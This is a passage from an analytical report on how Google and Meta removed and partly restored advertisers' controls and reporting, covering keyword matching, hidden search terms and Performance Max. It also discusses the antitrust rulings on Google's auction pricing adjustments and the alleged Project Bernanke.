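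| Direct | Cap on existing customers' share of a Meta budget | Lost | By 2026 |
| Direct | Channel priorities and spending caps on Google | Gained | October 2026 |
| Test | Experiments with Performance Max and AI Max | Gained | By 2026 |
| Stop | Brand exclusions in Performance Max | Gained | Before 2025 |
| Stop | Account-wide opt-out from Google's search partners | Gained | 2024 |
| Stop | Negative keywords in Performance Max | Gained | 2025 |
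| Stop | Device and age limits in Performance Max | Gained | 2025 |
| Stop | Removal of machine-made ad material in Performance Max | Gained | 2025 |
| Stop | Customer-list exclusions in Performance Max | Gained | March 2026 |
| Stop | Meta's detailed targeting exclusions | Lost | January 2025 |
| Stop | Meta's placement exclusions, in most kinds of campaign | Being lost | Since August 2026 |

### How exact match stopped being exact

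In 2012 Google began matching keywords to plurals, misspellings and other "close variants", but advertisers could turn this off. Google (2014) announced that it would remove that option in September. Most advertisers had left the setting on and were unaffected, but the rest could no longer buy "kids scooters" without also buying "kid's scooter".

Google's *Close variants now connects more people with what they're looking for* (2017) announced that exact match would next ignore word order and small words, provided the meaning stayed the same. A keyword for flights to New York still wouldn't match a search for flights from New York. Advertisers could more or less predict which searches would match under this rule.

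It became harder for advertisers to predict which searches would show their ads when exact match began to include searches with the same intent as the keyword. Google's *Match the intent of a search with close variants* (2018) gives the example of a travel business with the keyword "yosemite camping". Its ad could now appear for "yosemite national park ca camping" but not for "best yosemite camping", because Google judged that the second search had a different intent. Somebody looking for the best campsite presumably wants to camp, so a travel agent could reasonably have decided differently, but Google's software now made that decision.

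Google then extended phrase match to words with the same meaning, as *Reach more of the right customers with phrase match* (2019) describes. The same change applied to the broad match modifier, which let advertisers mark words that a search had to contain. In 2021 Google merged the modifier into phrase match, according to *About changes to phrase match and broad match modifier*. Google's *Keyword close variants* now states that close variants apply to every match type and that "there's no way to opt out."

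Google loosened exact match because people word similar searches so differently. In a year and a half, Americans searched for deodorant in more than 150,000 different ways, and no shop could list them all. Each change also had a small effect. In Google's early tests, the 2017 change increased exact match clicks by up to 3 percent on average, and the 2018 change by 3 percent. But advertisers who wanted help with unfamiliar wording already had broad match, and after 2014, those who didn't want that help had no setting that worked as exact match once had.

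In both 2014 and 2017, Google advised advertisers to control the extra traffic with negative keywords, which are words or phrases that keep an ad out of a search. Negative keywords match more literally than ordinary ones. The keyword "hiking boots" can show an ad to somebody searching for "trekking boots", but the negative keyword "repair" blocks only that word and its misspellings, so the ad can still appear for "mend hiking boots". Although one keyword can match dozens of wordings, the advertiser has to block each unwanted wording separately, and can only do that after finding out what it is.

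### The searches that disappeared

The search terms report shows advertisers the actual searches that led to an ad. It can also show the keyword that Google matched to each search, how close the match was, and the clicks, cost and conversions that followed. Google's *About the search terms report* gives the example of an optician who discovers that people searching for "wine glasses" are seeing ads for spectacles, and adds "wine" as a negative keyword. Advertisers can also add searches that lead to many sales as keywords.

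In September 2020 Google stopped showing advertisers the searches that too few people had made across all of Google, even if the advertiser had paid for a click. The boot shop would still see "waterproof hiking boots" but probably not "boots for wide feet and bad ankles under 90 dollars". Search Engine Roundtable recorded the first reactions. One advertiser complained that she might now pay for irrelevant searches without learning which words to block.

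Several advertising agencies measured the loss by comparing the spending listed in the search terms report with their clients' total search spending. *Google Ads Removes Search Terms for 28% of Paid Search Budgets* (Turbett, Edrington and Konowal, 2020) found that the listed share for Seer Interactive's clients fell from 98.7 to 71.0 percent overnight. It stayed there for the next week, which rules out a delay in the data. MediaPost's *Numbers Behind Google Fallout From September Search Term Update* gives similar results from the agency Tinuiti, and QueryClick's *How to Handle Reduced Visibility in Google Ads’ Search Term Reports* describes a much larger loss.

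Collin Slattery, founder of the agency Taikun Digital, and Mark Meyerson of the agency One Egg Digital later studied how much was still missing. MediaPost's *Google Scrapes Profit From Heavy Use Of Hidden Search Terms* covers Slattery's 2025 analysis of $20 million in spending. Meyerson examined his own company's accounts in Search Engine Land's *Google is hiding search data from advertisers and profiting*.

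| Who measured it | What they covered | Hidden spending before the cut | Hidden spending after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seer Interactive | Its clients' search spending | 1.3% | 29.0% |
| Tinuiti | US text ads on desktop computers | 2% | 26% |
| Tinuiti | US text ads on phones | 4% | 25% |
| QueryClick | Search campaigns it manages | 6.8% | 44.7% |
| Slattery | 779 search campaigns in 2025 | | 26.7% |
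| Slattery | 154 shopping campaigns in 2025 | | 33.5% |
| Meyerson | One agency's accounts | | About 40% |

The best estimate of the hidden share of search ad spending is 25 to 30 percent. Seer, Tinuiti and Slattery all found shares in that range, with different clients and over a span of five years. Match types may explain some of the higher figures, since Meyerson found about half of spending hidden for phrase match but only a percentage in the teens for exact match. None of these samples is random, and individual accounts vary widely, from 12.6 to 73.3 percent in Slattery's data. At 28 percent, the boot shop would spend $280 of its monthly $1,000 on searches its owner can't see.

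A year later Google appeared to restore some of this data. *Improving the search terms report while maintaining user privacy* (Naresh, 2021) announced that the report would show more searches because advertisers had asked for more data. But the new rows were searches in which people saw the ad and didn't click, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search terms report adds historical query data for impressions without clicks*. These rows help an advertiser spot a bad match before paying for it, but they accounted for none of the spending missing from the report, because advertisers pay for clicks. Google also said that from February 2022 it would remove older records that fell below the threshold, including searches advertisers had been able to read before the cut.

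### What the hidden searches were worth

Turbett and colleagues say Seer had found more than $40 million of inefficient spending over three years, mostly in searches with very few clicks, which gave the agency a particular reason to care about rare searches. Some of that spending may only have looked inefficient. If 3 percent of clicks on well-matched searches lead to a sale, a well-matched search with a single click will show no sale 97 times out of 100. The lack of a sale after one click is therefore little evidence that the search was a bad match.

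Seer's better method was to add up all the searches containing a given word. In one account, searches containing "ppc" had cost $2,727 in total, though no single search stood out. The boot shop might find that different searches containing "resole" had brought 200 clicks and no sales. It would have expected about six sales at its usual rate, so it could block the word with some confidence. The 2020 cut removed many of the rare searches that make up such totals from the report.

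Slattery tried to estimate the loss in dollars. In his sample, visible searches brought in $5.60 of revenue per ad dollar and hidden ones $2.59, and he concluded that hidden terms cost 85 cents in "forced inefficiency" for each dollar of advertising. Only about 28 cents of each dollar went to hidden searches, so the 85 cents can't be wasted ad spending. It is close to 28 percent of the gap between the two returns, which is the extra revenue the hidden searches would have brought in if they had sold as well as the visible ones.

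Nearly all of the gap in ROAS between visible and hidden searches came from campaigns built around the advertisers' own brand names. In other campaigns, visible searches had a ROAS of 1.90 and hidden ones 1.88. Brand searches have high reported returns partly because many of those customers would have bought anyway, as eBay found, so a lower ROAS on the hidden searches isn't good evidence of waste. Slattery suspects that Google was matching non-brand searches to brand campaigns. If so, the hidden searches would be expected to sell less well, and his data support a complaint about control more strongly than one about money, because Google put other searches into campaigns that advertisers had set up for their own names, and nobody outside Google could see which ones.

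Slattery also found that hidden clicks cost $1.88 on average, compared with $1.24 for visible ones. He argues that advertisers can't leave auctions they don't know about, so more of them bid and prices rise. This is plausible, but brand clicks are cheap and mostly visible, which would explain part of the difference by itself.

### The privacy explanation

Google says the threshold protects searchers' privacy. Ginny Marvin, its liaison to advertisers, told Slattery that the change was "solely privacy-driven", in a reply that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced in *Google Ads Defends Hidden Search Terms As Solely Privacy Driven* (2025). She added that the system enters an auction when it predicts that doing so will help meet the advertiser's target, whether or not the search will appear in a report.

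Meyerson rejects the privacy argument because the report never linked searches to user accounts. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads hidden search terms cost advertisers*, Slattery believes the real purpose is to make money from poor-quality traffic.

Meyerson's objection is too hasty, because a search made by only one person can identify that person even without an account attached. People type names, addresses and illnesses into search boxes. If an advertiser received just one click from such a search, it might also match the search to an order placed a few minutes later that included a name and delivery address.

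But privacy is a better reason to hide the words of a rare search than to hide the total cost of a large group of such searches. Google publishes a second report, search terms insights, which groups searches into themes and includes those below the threshold. Ivitskiy (2026), in *44.0% of the Median Account's Search Clicks Land in Google's Leftover Category*, examined 6.6 million clicks from that report in accounts managed by one agency. In the median account, 44 percent of the clicks were in a single row called "other search terms", where Google puts terms that attract little spending. The report shows the conversions and their value for each row, but not the cost. The total cost of a theme with several hundred clicks would identify nobody, and an advertiser needs it to decide whether the theme is worth buying.

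### Performance Max without a breakdown

For more than three years after Performance Max launched, Google didn't tell advertisers how much of their money went to Search, YouTube, Gmail or other channels. It also didn't give them the search terms report they had in ordinary campaigns. No privacy argument applied to this larger reporting gap, according to AdExchanger's *Advertisers Finally Win Key Transparency Concessions From Google’s Performance Max*.

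In 2024 a Google spokesperson defended the omission, writing that Performance Max "intentionally doesn't show channel-specific KPIs" (key performance indicators, such as cost per sale) because they could mislead (Search Engine Land, *Google says Performance Max ‘intentionally’ doesn’t show channel-specific KPIs*). A channel with a better average return might still return less on the next dollar spent. Julie Bacchini, who runs the marketing firm Neptune Moon, paraphrased Google's answer as "Trust us to always do what's best."

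Google's point about averages is correct. In the lamp shop example, where each sale brings in $100, suppose the campaign buys three sales on Search for $10, $20 and $45, and two on YouTube for $40 and $45. The average return is 4 on Search and about 2.4 on YouTube, so the owner may want to move YouTube's $85 to Search. But if the next two sales on Search would cost $50 and $55, the $85 would buy only one of them, and the shop would end up with four sales instead of five.

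But the same objection applies to the campaign's overall ROAS, which Google has always reported and which advertisers enter as a target. That average hid the lamp shop's unprofitable third sale. If averages mislead, Google could also report the cost of the most recent sales on each channel, which would help an owner far more than no figure at all.

Tal Akabas, a product director at Google, gave AdExchanger a second reason. Google wanted advertisers to use Performance Max to branch out from buying one channel at a time, and it worried that they would misread detailed figures or not know what to do with them. Shamsul Chowdhury of the agency Jellyfish shares some of that worry, warning in Digiday's *Google is slowly opening its black box* that advertisers may put a lot of money into the channel that looks best and disrupt a combination that was working.

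This argument has some merit. A person can see a video and search for the product a week later, so the channel credited with the sale may not have produced it alone. But to measure how much a channel contributes, the advertiser needs a test with that channel removed, and it can't plan one without knowing where the ads run.

### What the channel report can and can't do

*Channel performance and more reporting coming to Performance Max* (Akabas, 2025) announced a breakdown by channel, the search terms report, and fuller figures for each headline, picture and video. The channel report gives impressions, clicks, conversions, conversion value and cost for seven channels, including YouTube, Maps and Google's search partners. Its data starts on 6 June 2025, so advertisers can't use it to see where their earlier spending went.

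According to Smarter Ecommerce's *PMax Channel Reports are here!*, the first version covered one campaign at a time and showed cost and revenue without calculating the return. It also put Shopping ads under Search and counted "interactions" that could mean a click in one channel and ten seconds of video in another. Advertisers could download the data and calculate the missing ratios themselves, so these problems were mostly nuisances.

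Even so, advertisers could learn things from the report that they couldn't easily have learned otherwise. Michelle Merklin of the agency Tinuiti told Digiday that Performance Max turned out to be much more of a search campaign than Google had suggested. Less than 10 percent of spending by Tinuiti's clients went to video. An advertiser who had chosen the product to reach people on YouTube could now see that most of the money was going elsewhere.

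Merklin's main complaint was that clients could see the figures but not act on them. Google's *About the channel performance report for Performance Max* advised advertisers who thought a channel was getting too much money to supply better material for the other channels, improve their audience hints or check their conversion tracking. It also described account-wide exclusions for unsuitable content and suggested running an ordinary Search campaign alongside. Jamie MacEwan of the research firm Enders Analysis told Digiday that advertisers who wanted to drop a channel could run separate campaigns for the others, but that this would mean extra work and giving up the automation they had signed up for.

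When a channel receives nothing and no fault appears, the help page says the system is probably finding better returns elsewhere. That may well be true, but because the system is designed to seek better returns, the standard explanation would be the same even if its predictions for that channel were poor. The owner has no figures on the auctions the optimizer passed up.

In October 2026 advertisers gained a way to act on part of the report. They can mark channels as high or low priority, and Google funds the high-priority ones first, as long as they meet the campaign's target. They can also cap a low-priority channel at a percentage of the daily budget. *Google Ads lets PMax advertisers set Search partner spend to 0%* (Rijo, 2026) reports Marvin's statement that the cap for search partners can be set to zero, though Google says caps work on a "best effort" basis.

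In Performance Max, however, Search, YouTube, Gmail, Discover and Maps form a single block called "Google channels". The boot shop can put that block ahead of search partners and the Display Network, which places ads on other companies' sites, but it can't put Search ahead of YouTube. The new control therefore doesn't help if the channel report shows that the shop spent $300 on YouTube and sold nothing there. Osmundson (2026), in *Google Ads Gives You More Channel Control*, tells advertisers to consider this grouping before they use the caps to curb unwanted spending.

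The placement report is even narrower, because it counts ad appearances but not clicks, cost or sales. Google's *Find or create placement reports for your Performance Max campaigns* tells advertisers to use it for brand safety, not to judge performance.

### Who chose the search and the headline

AI Max raised a different reporting problem, because one ad could combine the advertiser's choices with Google's. In October 2026 an advertiser noticed four new columns in a search terms report, which showed the source of the match, the landing page, the headline and the description for each search. Rijo (2026), in *Google Ads search terms report adds 4 source columns for AI Max*, found no announcement from Google and no mention of the columns on its help page.

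The account belonged to a car wash and had 353 clicks in 30 days. In most of the rows Rijo could see, the match came from AI Max, and every page, headline and description came from the advertiser. The search "car wash near me" appeared repeatedly with different headlines, each with its own click count. Google had long reported searches and headlines separately, so an advertiser could know that a headline was popular without knowing what people had searched for when they saw it.

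This helps an owner find the cause of a bad ad. If someone looking for boot repairs sees an offer on new boots, the owner can use the columns to decide whether to block the search or rewrite the headline. The columns don't show why the system matched the search. They also don't show whether the shop would have missed the click without AI Max, because a row labelled as an AI Max match looks the same whether or not another of the shop's campaigns would have matched the search.

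### What Meta took away

Meta's detailed targeting exclusions let advertisers hide ads from people with a particular interest, job or habit. A wedding photographer could target engaged couples and exclude other photographers, who might look at the ad but were unlikely to hire a competitor. Meta ended these exclusions in January 2025.

If the optimizer counts bookings, it may learn by itself to avoid other photographers, since they don't book, but if it counts clicks or enquiries, it may favour them. The exclusion let the photographer tell the system what she already knew, without paying for the clicks it would need to learn it.

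Advertisers lost the cap on existing customers' share of the budget when Meta's older shopping campaigns ended. Meanwhile, Google was adding comparable limits. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads PMax Audience Exclusions & New Reporting* (2026) describes a Performance Max setting that excludes everyone on a customer list the advertiser supplies.

### How many vetoes came back

Of the 15 gains in the table, six let an advertiser stop something, seven only show what the system has done, one directs spending between channels, and one is for testing. One of the six, removing a machine-written headline, gives less control than the others because the ad may already have run. The 0 percent cap on search partners would also let advertisers stop something if "best effort" turned out to mean zero.

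The count depends on how one divides the tools. Negative keywords and shared lists of them could be two entries, and so could age and device limits. The count also makes the reports look less useful than they are, because some vetoes don't work without them. The boot shop couldn't make much use of negative keywords in Performance Max until it could see the searches. With both tools, the shop has nearly what it has in an ordinary Search campaign, for the part of Performance Max where Tinuiti's clients spent most of their money. Negative keywords cover only Search and Shopping ads, so they don't apply on YouTube or in Gmail.

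Brand exclusions are also useful because they keep Performance Max from showing ads on searches for the shop's own name when an exact match keyword doesn't. The keyword normally takes priority over Performance Max, but Google's *About Performance Max campaigns* lists exceptions, such as a Search campaign with a limited budget.

Advertisers have gained some control inside Performance Max, but almost all of it was control that Performance Max had lacked from the start. The controls and reports they had lost in earlier tools have mostly not come back. Google has not restored literal exact match, literal phrase match or reporting of the rare searches that advertisers paid for, and Meta has not restored its targeting exclusions, its placement exclusions or its cap on existing customers.

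Rijo (2026), in *Google's Performance Max may stop serving brand searches*, reports that Google may next stop Performance Max from showing ads on searches for a company's name and leave those searches to separate Search campaigns. Many advertisers have wanted this since Performance Max launched. Others, like the kitchenware company Caraway, did better with those searches included, but Google has offered no setting to keep them, no report and no date for the change.

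### What prompted the returns

Google usually attributes these changes to customer requests. Akabas called channel reporting a "top-requested feature", and a spokesperson told Digiday that it was a direct response to advertisers' need for transparency. AdExchanger describes the same period as five years of advertisers screaming and waving their arms.

The search partner report came more specifically in response to Adalytics research on where the ads were running. Search Engine Roundtable links the report to press coverage of search ads on pornographic sites and sites under sanctions. According to AdExchanger, brand exclusions followed anger that Performance Max was buying ads on searches for advertisers' own names and getting credit for sales that were about to happen anyway.

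By the time Google announced the channel report, more than a million advertisers were using Performance Max. That timing fits equally well with both Akabas's account that Google wanted people to see results before details and AdExchanger's suggestion that Google had to limit what it revealed so that advertisers wouldn't abandon the product. Google has published nothing that shows which reason mattered more.

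Customer demand can't be the whole explanation, because advertisers also asked for things they didn't get. They were upset when Google loosened exact matching in 2017, according to a history of match types on Search Engine Roundtable. A federal judge later counted that change and the 2020 cut among the ways Google had made its search ads worse, but Google has reversed neither.

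## When the company running the optimizer also sells the ads

In an automated search campaign, Google estimates what a click is worth to the boot shop and chooses the bid. It also runs the auction, collects the payment and reports how many boots the ad sold. This gives Google a conflict of interest, like that of a house buyer's agent who is also the seller and the auctioneer.

The shop and Google both benefit when the ad reaches people who want boots, because a shop that sells more can pay more for its clicks. Their interests conflict over the price of a click. If a click brings the shop $1.20 of profit before advertising costs, the shop gains at any price below $1.20, but each extra cent Google charges reduces the shop's profit by a cent.

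The best evidence of how Google has handled this conflict comes from an antitrust case that the US Justice Department and a group of states brought in 2020 over its search business. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. The illegal acts were the contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google's treatment of advertisers was used as evidence of what the monopoly allowed it to do. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) quotes Google's internal records at length. Mehta gave those records more weight than the trial testimony of Google employees who would not stand by what they or their colleagues had written.

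### How Google raised prices without touching the bids

According to the opinion, Google ranked text ads by a score:

score = bid × predicted click rate − β

The β is a deduction for the risk that the ad will make people less willing to look at ads in future. This example omits it for simplicity. If the boot shop bids $2 with a predicted click rate of 10 percent, its score is 0.20. If a shoe chain bids $1.50 with a rate of 8 percent, its score is 0.12. The shop wins and pays the minimum it needs to stay ahead, which is 0.12 ÷ 0.10, or $1.20.

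Google could change that price with what its staff called "pricing knobs". One of them, squashing, raised the runner-up's predicted click rate above Google's real estimate. If Google raises the chain's rate from 8 to 9 percent, the chain's score becomes 0.135 and the shop pays $1.35. That is 12.5 percent more for the same click with the same bid, and the shop's account doesn't show why.

The extra links and lines of text that can appear in an ad were originally free, but Google began charging for them through format pricing. In 2019 it replaced format pricing with a randomized auction that occasionally swapped the scores of the top two ads, so that the runner-up won. To be sure of the top position, an advertiser had to outbid the runner-up by a wider margin. Advertisers couldn't opt out.

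| Adjustment | What Google changed | What Google's records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Squashing | The runner-up's predicted click rate | About half of the added revenue remained after advertisers reacted |
| Format pricing | The charge for extra links and text | About 20% of text ad revenue per thousand searches by the time Google replaced it |
| Randomized auction | Which of the top two ads won, at random | Tests predicted top-position clicks would cost about 6% more on computers and 5% more on phones |

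A Google executive testified that the main purpose of squashing was to stop a few large advertisers from winning every auction in a category. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found little support for this in the records. After squashing, Google showed the same ads on about 95 percent of searches. Its staff called the result "desirable" when click prices rose and "undesirable" when a change in the ranking kept them from rising. In the example, too, the chain loses with or without squashing.

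Google had no measure of the right price either. Staff working on format pricing admitted they had "no way to say what formats should cost" and decided to follow long-term revenue instead. They also used price changes to reach revenue targets. When growth was at risk of falling short, Google could declare a "Code Yellow", which made finding more revenue the top priority. Its search revenue grew by close to 21 percent in eight of the nine years to 2018.

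### Price rises the size of ordinary noise

Google's staff worried that advertisers would react badly to a sudden increase, so they raised prices in steps small enough to look like the auction's normal fluctuations. One record called a 10 percent rise in the cost per click "safe" because it was within the usual weekly variation. Another described 15 percent as "probably an acceptable level of change", noting that click prices already changed by 10 percent or more in a week for half of advertisers. Staff planned to phase in a large 2020 increase on searches for particular websites over 18 months.

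That figure for weekly movement allows a rough estimate of how well the rises were hidden. If half of advertisers see their price change by at least 10 percent from one week to the next, a typical advertiser's weekly price has a standard deviation of about 10 percent. By the formula used earlier for lift tests, the boot shop would need more than 60 weeks of prices before a 5 percent rise, and as many after it, for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, assuming nothing else changed in those two-plus years. If Google made such a rise every six months, the owner would never have a long enough period without another rise to make the comparison.

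Google could measure the same change easily. In 2017 it ran a randomized experiment that charged 15 percent of advertisers much higher format prices for six weeks, and it found that half of the initial revenue gain lasted. The boot shop may have been one of those advertisers, but it can't afford to run such a large experiment itself.

Telling advertisers would have interfered with the experiments. Staff worried that advertisers who knew would "attempt to game us and convince us to abandon the experiment", while those who didn't know would react naturally to a price they couldn't influence. This is a good reason for secrecy during a short test, but a poor one for staying silent once the higher price is permanent. When Google later studied how advertisers explained changes in their click prices, 85 percent of the explanations were the advertiser's own actions, competition or the season, and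 few blamed Google.

At trial, Google argued that its ads had improved by more than their price had risen. Its economist, Mark Israel, pointed out that people clicked on about 10 percent of text ads in 2011 and more than 30 percent in 2021. Mehta accepted that more clicks might mean better results for advertisers, but he thought the growth of online shopping and mobile search could explain much of the increase. Advertisers also pay for each click, so a higher click rate doesn't make each click more valuable unless a larger share of the people who click go on to buy.

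### More bidders and less information

Mehta also found that Google had "degraded" its text ads by no longer letting advertisers opt out of looser keyword matching and by giving them less information in the search terms report. The opinion also describes how Google's staff understood these changes and how looser matching affects prices.

When Google began matching keywords to misspellings, the advertisers who opted out accounted for about a quarter of ad revenue. They included Amazon and many of Google's other largest customers. Google removed the opt-out in 2014, although it acknowledged in an internal record that this "[r]emove[d] control from advertisers".

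Looser matching also puts more advertisers into each auction, and the winner's price depends on the runner-up's bid. Suppose bids are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $2. With three bidders, the average second-highest bid is $1. With five, it is about $1.33. The real effect is probably smaller, because an optimizer that rates a search as a poor match will bid very little for it. But more bidders still push prices up, as Google's executives agreed at trial. An advertiser who pays for a badly matched click loses money on it, and even one who loses the auction can raise the price for somebody whose ad matches well.

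The records complicate Google's claim that it cut the search terms report to protect privacy. Adam Juda, a Google vice president, questioned in an email whether the change could or should become a privacy measure "without a lot of thought". Another employee wrote that a search isn't personal information even if only one person has ever made it. But the final decision, to list a search only if it had 50 recorded appearances a day, did rest on treating searches as personal data, though according to the same record Google had reasonable arguments for not doing so.

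These passages show that some of Google's staff doubted the privacy argument, but not that Google cut the report to earn more from searches advertisers couldn't see. Google did know that the change would hurt customers. Expedia and Booking.com had told it that they would be harmed, and JPMorgan Chase estimated that the share of keywords it couldn't see rose from about 5 to 20 percent. Google didn't tell advertisers what the new threshold was.

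### Bidding against somebody who can see the bid

A second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, works well for bidders only if the auctioneer keeps to the rules. An auctioneer who can read the bids could raise the price by inventing a bid just below the highest one. The winner sees only the final price, so it can't tell an invented bid from a real one. A first-price auction prevents this because the winner pays its own bid, but every bidder then has to guess how far below its true value it can safely bid.

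Economists say that an auctioneer who can change the rules after seeing the bids lacks commitment. In the search case, Google inflated the scores of real rivals, which raises the winner's price much as inventing rivals would. In Mehta's example, an advertiser values an ad at $10 and would pay up to $9, while the runner-up's bid would set the price at $5. Google's adjustments push the price toward $9. A serious competitor, if one existed, could offer the same ad for $7.

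An advertiser that bids by hand can protect itself by bidding less than a click is worth. If the boot shop suspects that Google will push its price up to its bid, it might offer 80 cents for the $1.20 click, though it would then lose some clicks that were worth buying. In an automated campaign, Google chooses the bids on the shop's behalf. Because it does so using the shop's target, its sales and the predicted value of every click, the company running the auction also knows the most the shop would pay.

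The shop can still protect itself by stating an average target, as Mehta (the auction researcher, not the judge) and Perlroth proposed. Suppose the shop has a target ROAS of 4 and an ample budget, and its ads bring in $4,000 of credited revenue for $1,000 of spending. If Google raises the price of every click by 10 percent, the optimizer can't buy the same clicks and stay on target, so it has to give up the most expensive ones. The shop makes fewer sales, but Google can't collect more than a quarter of the revenue it credits to the ads.

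That shifts the conflict to how Google counts sales. If Google credits the same ads with $4,400, the optimizer can spend $1,100 and still report a return of 4. A more generous attribution rule can therefore raise what the advertiser pays for the same ads, as squashing did, without any change to the auction. An advertiser who relies on a target is safer from price adjustments but more exposed to errors in the count.

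The search opinion does not show that Google changed attribution for this reason. The closest thing to evidence is Purkayastha's complaint that Meta inflated the revenue from its Shops ads, which remains an allegation. But the incentive follows from the arithmetic, and it grows as more advertisers let the optimizer bid toward a target. The pricing records in the search case mostly date from 2017 to 2020, so they are better evidence about the auction than about the automated campaigns now built around it.

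### Project Bernanke

Google adjusted the auction in search, and plaintiffs have accused it of altering the bids it placed for its own clients in display advertising on other companies' websites. Google's buying tool, Google Ads, entered those bids on AdX, Google's exchange for publishers' ad space, where other companies' buying tools also competed. AdExchanger's *More details revealed on Project Bernanke and Jedi Blue* describes a lawsuit led by Texas, which alleges that Google ran a secret program called Project Bernanke. The program allegedly used information from publishers' ad servers, the software that manages their ad space, to strengthen Google's own buying tools.

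Normally, according to Ad Tech Explained's *Google's Project Bernanke Explained*, Google Ads might submit bids of $20 and $16 per thousand ad appearances for two of its clients. The client that bid $20 won and paid $16. Google kept part of its clients' payments as its fee.

The alleged program moved that fee between auctions. Suppose an advertiser's price is $10 in each of two auctions, and Google usually keeps 15 percent and passes on a bid of $8.50. That bid wins the first auction, where no outside tool is competing, but loses the second to an outside bid of $9.50.

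| | Usual fee | Fee moved between auctions |
|---|---|---|
| First auction: publisher receives | $8.50 | $7.50 |
| First auction: Google keeps | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| Second auction: publisher receives | $9.50, from the outside buyer | $9.50, from Google |
| Second auction: Google keeps | Nothing | $0.50 |
| Google's total fee | $1.50 | $3.00 |

Google's average fee is still 15 percent of what its clients spend, but Google now wins both auctions. The first publisher loses a dollar, and the outside buyer loses an ad it would otherwise have won. The figures in this example are invented, but complaint text reposted in HackerNoon's *Google manipulates its fees* alleges that the fee reached 50 percent or more where Google faced no competition. It also alleges that the practice raised spending through Google Ads by 20 percent and profit by 30 percent. In a Google simulation, advertisers using other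 companies' tools spent 14 percent less on the exchange.

The advertiser in this example still pays $10 each time and gets two placements instead of one, so it isn't worse off. A client who looked only at its own results might have been pleased. But the bids reaching the exchange now reflected both what clients wanted to buy and where Google wanted to beat a competitor, and clients couldn't tell the two purposes apart. An agent willing to adjust its clients' bids for its own reasons could later do so in a way that hurt them.

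These claims, as described here, remain allegations. In April 2025 the federal court in Virginia ruled against Google in the Justice Department's separate case over advertising technology. The summary of conclusions in Judge Leonie Brinkema's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) doesn't mention Bernanke. Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized publisher ad servers and ad exchanges for display ads on the open web, and had illegally tied its two products together. On the buying side, where the alleged changes to clients' bids took place, she ruled that the plaintiffs had failed to prove the market they described. The judgment therefore establishes that Google abused its power over the sale of ad space, but gives weaker support to the claim that Google betrayed the advertisers it bid for.

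### What the courts ordered

Mehta had found that advertisers lost both exact match and part of their search reports because Google faced no real competition. In September 2025 he declined to restore either. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) gives different reasons for the two refusals.

The Justice Department and the states had asked for much more reporting data than Google removed in 2020. They wanted data on each appearance of an ad, including ads nobody clicked, whereas Google had always grouped the figures by search. A Google executive said this would cause an "explosion" of information. More importantly, the plaintiffs called no expert to testify that better reports would increase competition. An executive from a company that makes search advertising tools said only that more detail could help advertisers move money between search engines.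 Mehta concluded that advertisers would benefit from the data, but that the benefit to competition would not justify the burden of providing it.

Mehta agreed that the proposed remedy for exact match fitted the harm, but he objected that Google had removed the option more than ten years earlier and that the plaintiffs brought no advertiser to explain why it was still needed. Google argued that autobidding had made exact match largely unnecessary. The plaintiffs' marketing expert, Kinshuk Jerath, replied that keywords determine which searches an ad can enter, whereas autobidding sets the amount of the bid.

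Jerath's distinction is correct. It matters most to advertisers that must stay out of certain searches altogether, like the bank that needed a real exclusion on Meta, and to those that doubt the optimizer's predictions. Google is asking advertisers to accept the automated system in place of the control that would have let them avoid depending on it.

Judge Mehta ordered Google to disclose material changes to its text ad auctions. He reasoned that secrecy had helped Google earn monopoly profits, and that advertisers who knew about a change could adjust their bids. Google objected to the administrative burden and warned that disclosure might reveal trade secrets. Partly in response, Mehta narrowed the plaintiffs' proposal, which would have covered every change and could have meant thousands of reports a year. A technical committee and the plaintiffs are to decide what Google must report. The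 rules are meant to cover new launches or changes that Google expects to raise a typical advertiser's price by more than a certain percentage. The judgment lasts six years.

If the threshold were 5 percent for each change, Google could raise prices by 4 percent five times, a total of nearly 22 percent, without crossing it. The committee could prevent this by applying the threshold to the total change over a year.

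The order also concerns the auction, but the price of a click depends on the bids as well. Google chose to announce its August 2026 change to budget-limited campaigns, but the 2025 opinion doesn't specify whether Google would have to disclose a similar change to the bidding software or to attribution. Such a change could raise what advertisers pay without changing the auction rules.

Google and the government have both appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants to keep the monopoly finding but overturn the decision letting Google keep sharing ad revenue with Apple and others. In October Google asked the appeals court to throw out the monopoly finding, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).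 The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing over what the original order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has complained that the enforcers want measures beyond what the judge intended.

If Google wins its appeal, the appeals court would probably overturn the disclosure duty along with the rest of the judgment. The internal records would still show what Google's staff did to prices, whatever the court decides about the contracts with Apple and other companies.

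### Keeping the bidding agent separate

In the advertising technology case, the government wanted to remove the conflict by making Google sell its exchange. Government lawyers warned that Google could otherwise manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect", according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Google replied that a breakup would endanger a complex system that publishers depend on. On 2 September 2026, Brinkema refused to order a sale and instead set rules for Google's conduct.

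One of those rules applies directly to the optimizer. Google's main buying tool may no longer steer advertisers' bids to Google's own exchange unless the advertisers' return goals call for it (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). This resembles the duty of a human broker, who may buy from a related company if that is the best deal for the client.

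The exception could be wide, because nearly every automated campaign has a return goal. Suppose the optimizer sends 80 percent of a shop's display budget to Google's exchange and reports better returns there. To check this, a monitor would need to know what the same money would have earned elsewhere. Comparing the reported returns wouldn't be enough, since Google counts the sales and the optimizer chose different people on each exchange. The monitor would have to send some bids to each exchange at random and compare the sales they caused.

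Brinkema also changed the auction rules. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* reports that Google must share live bid data from its exchange with rival ad servers and may no longer use "last look" on open-web display ads. Last look let Google's exchange see the best outside offer before deciding whether to beat it.

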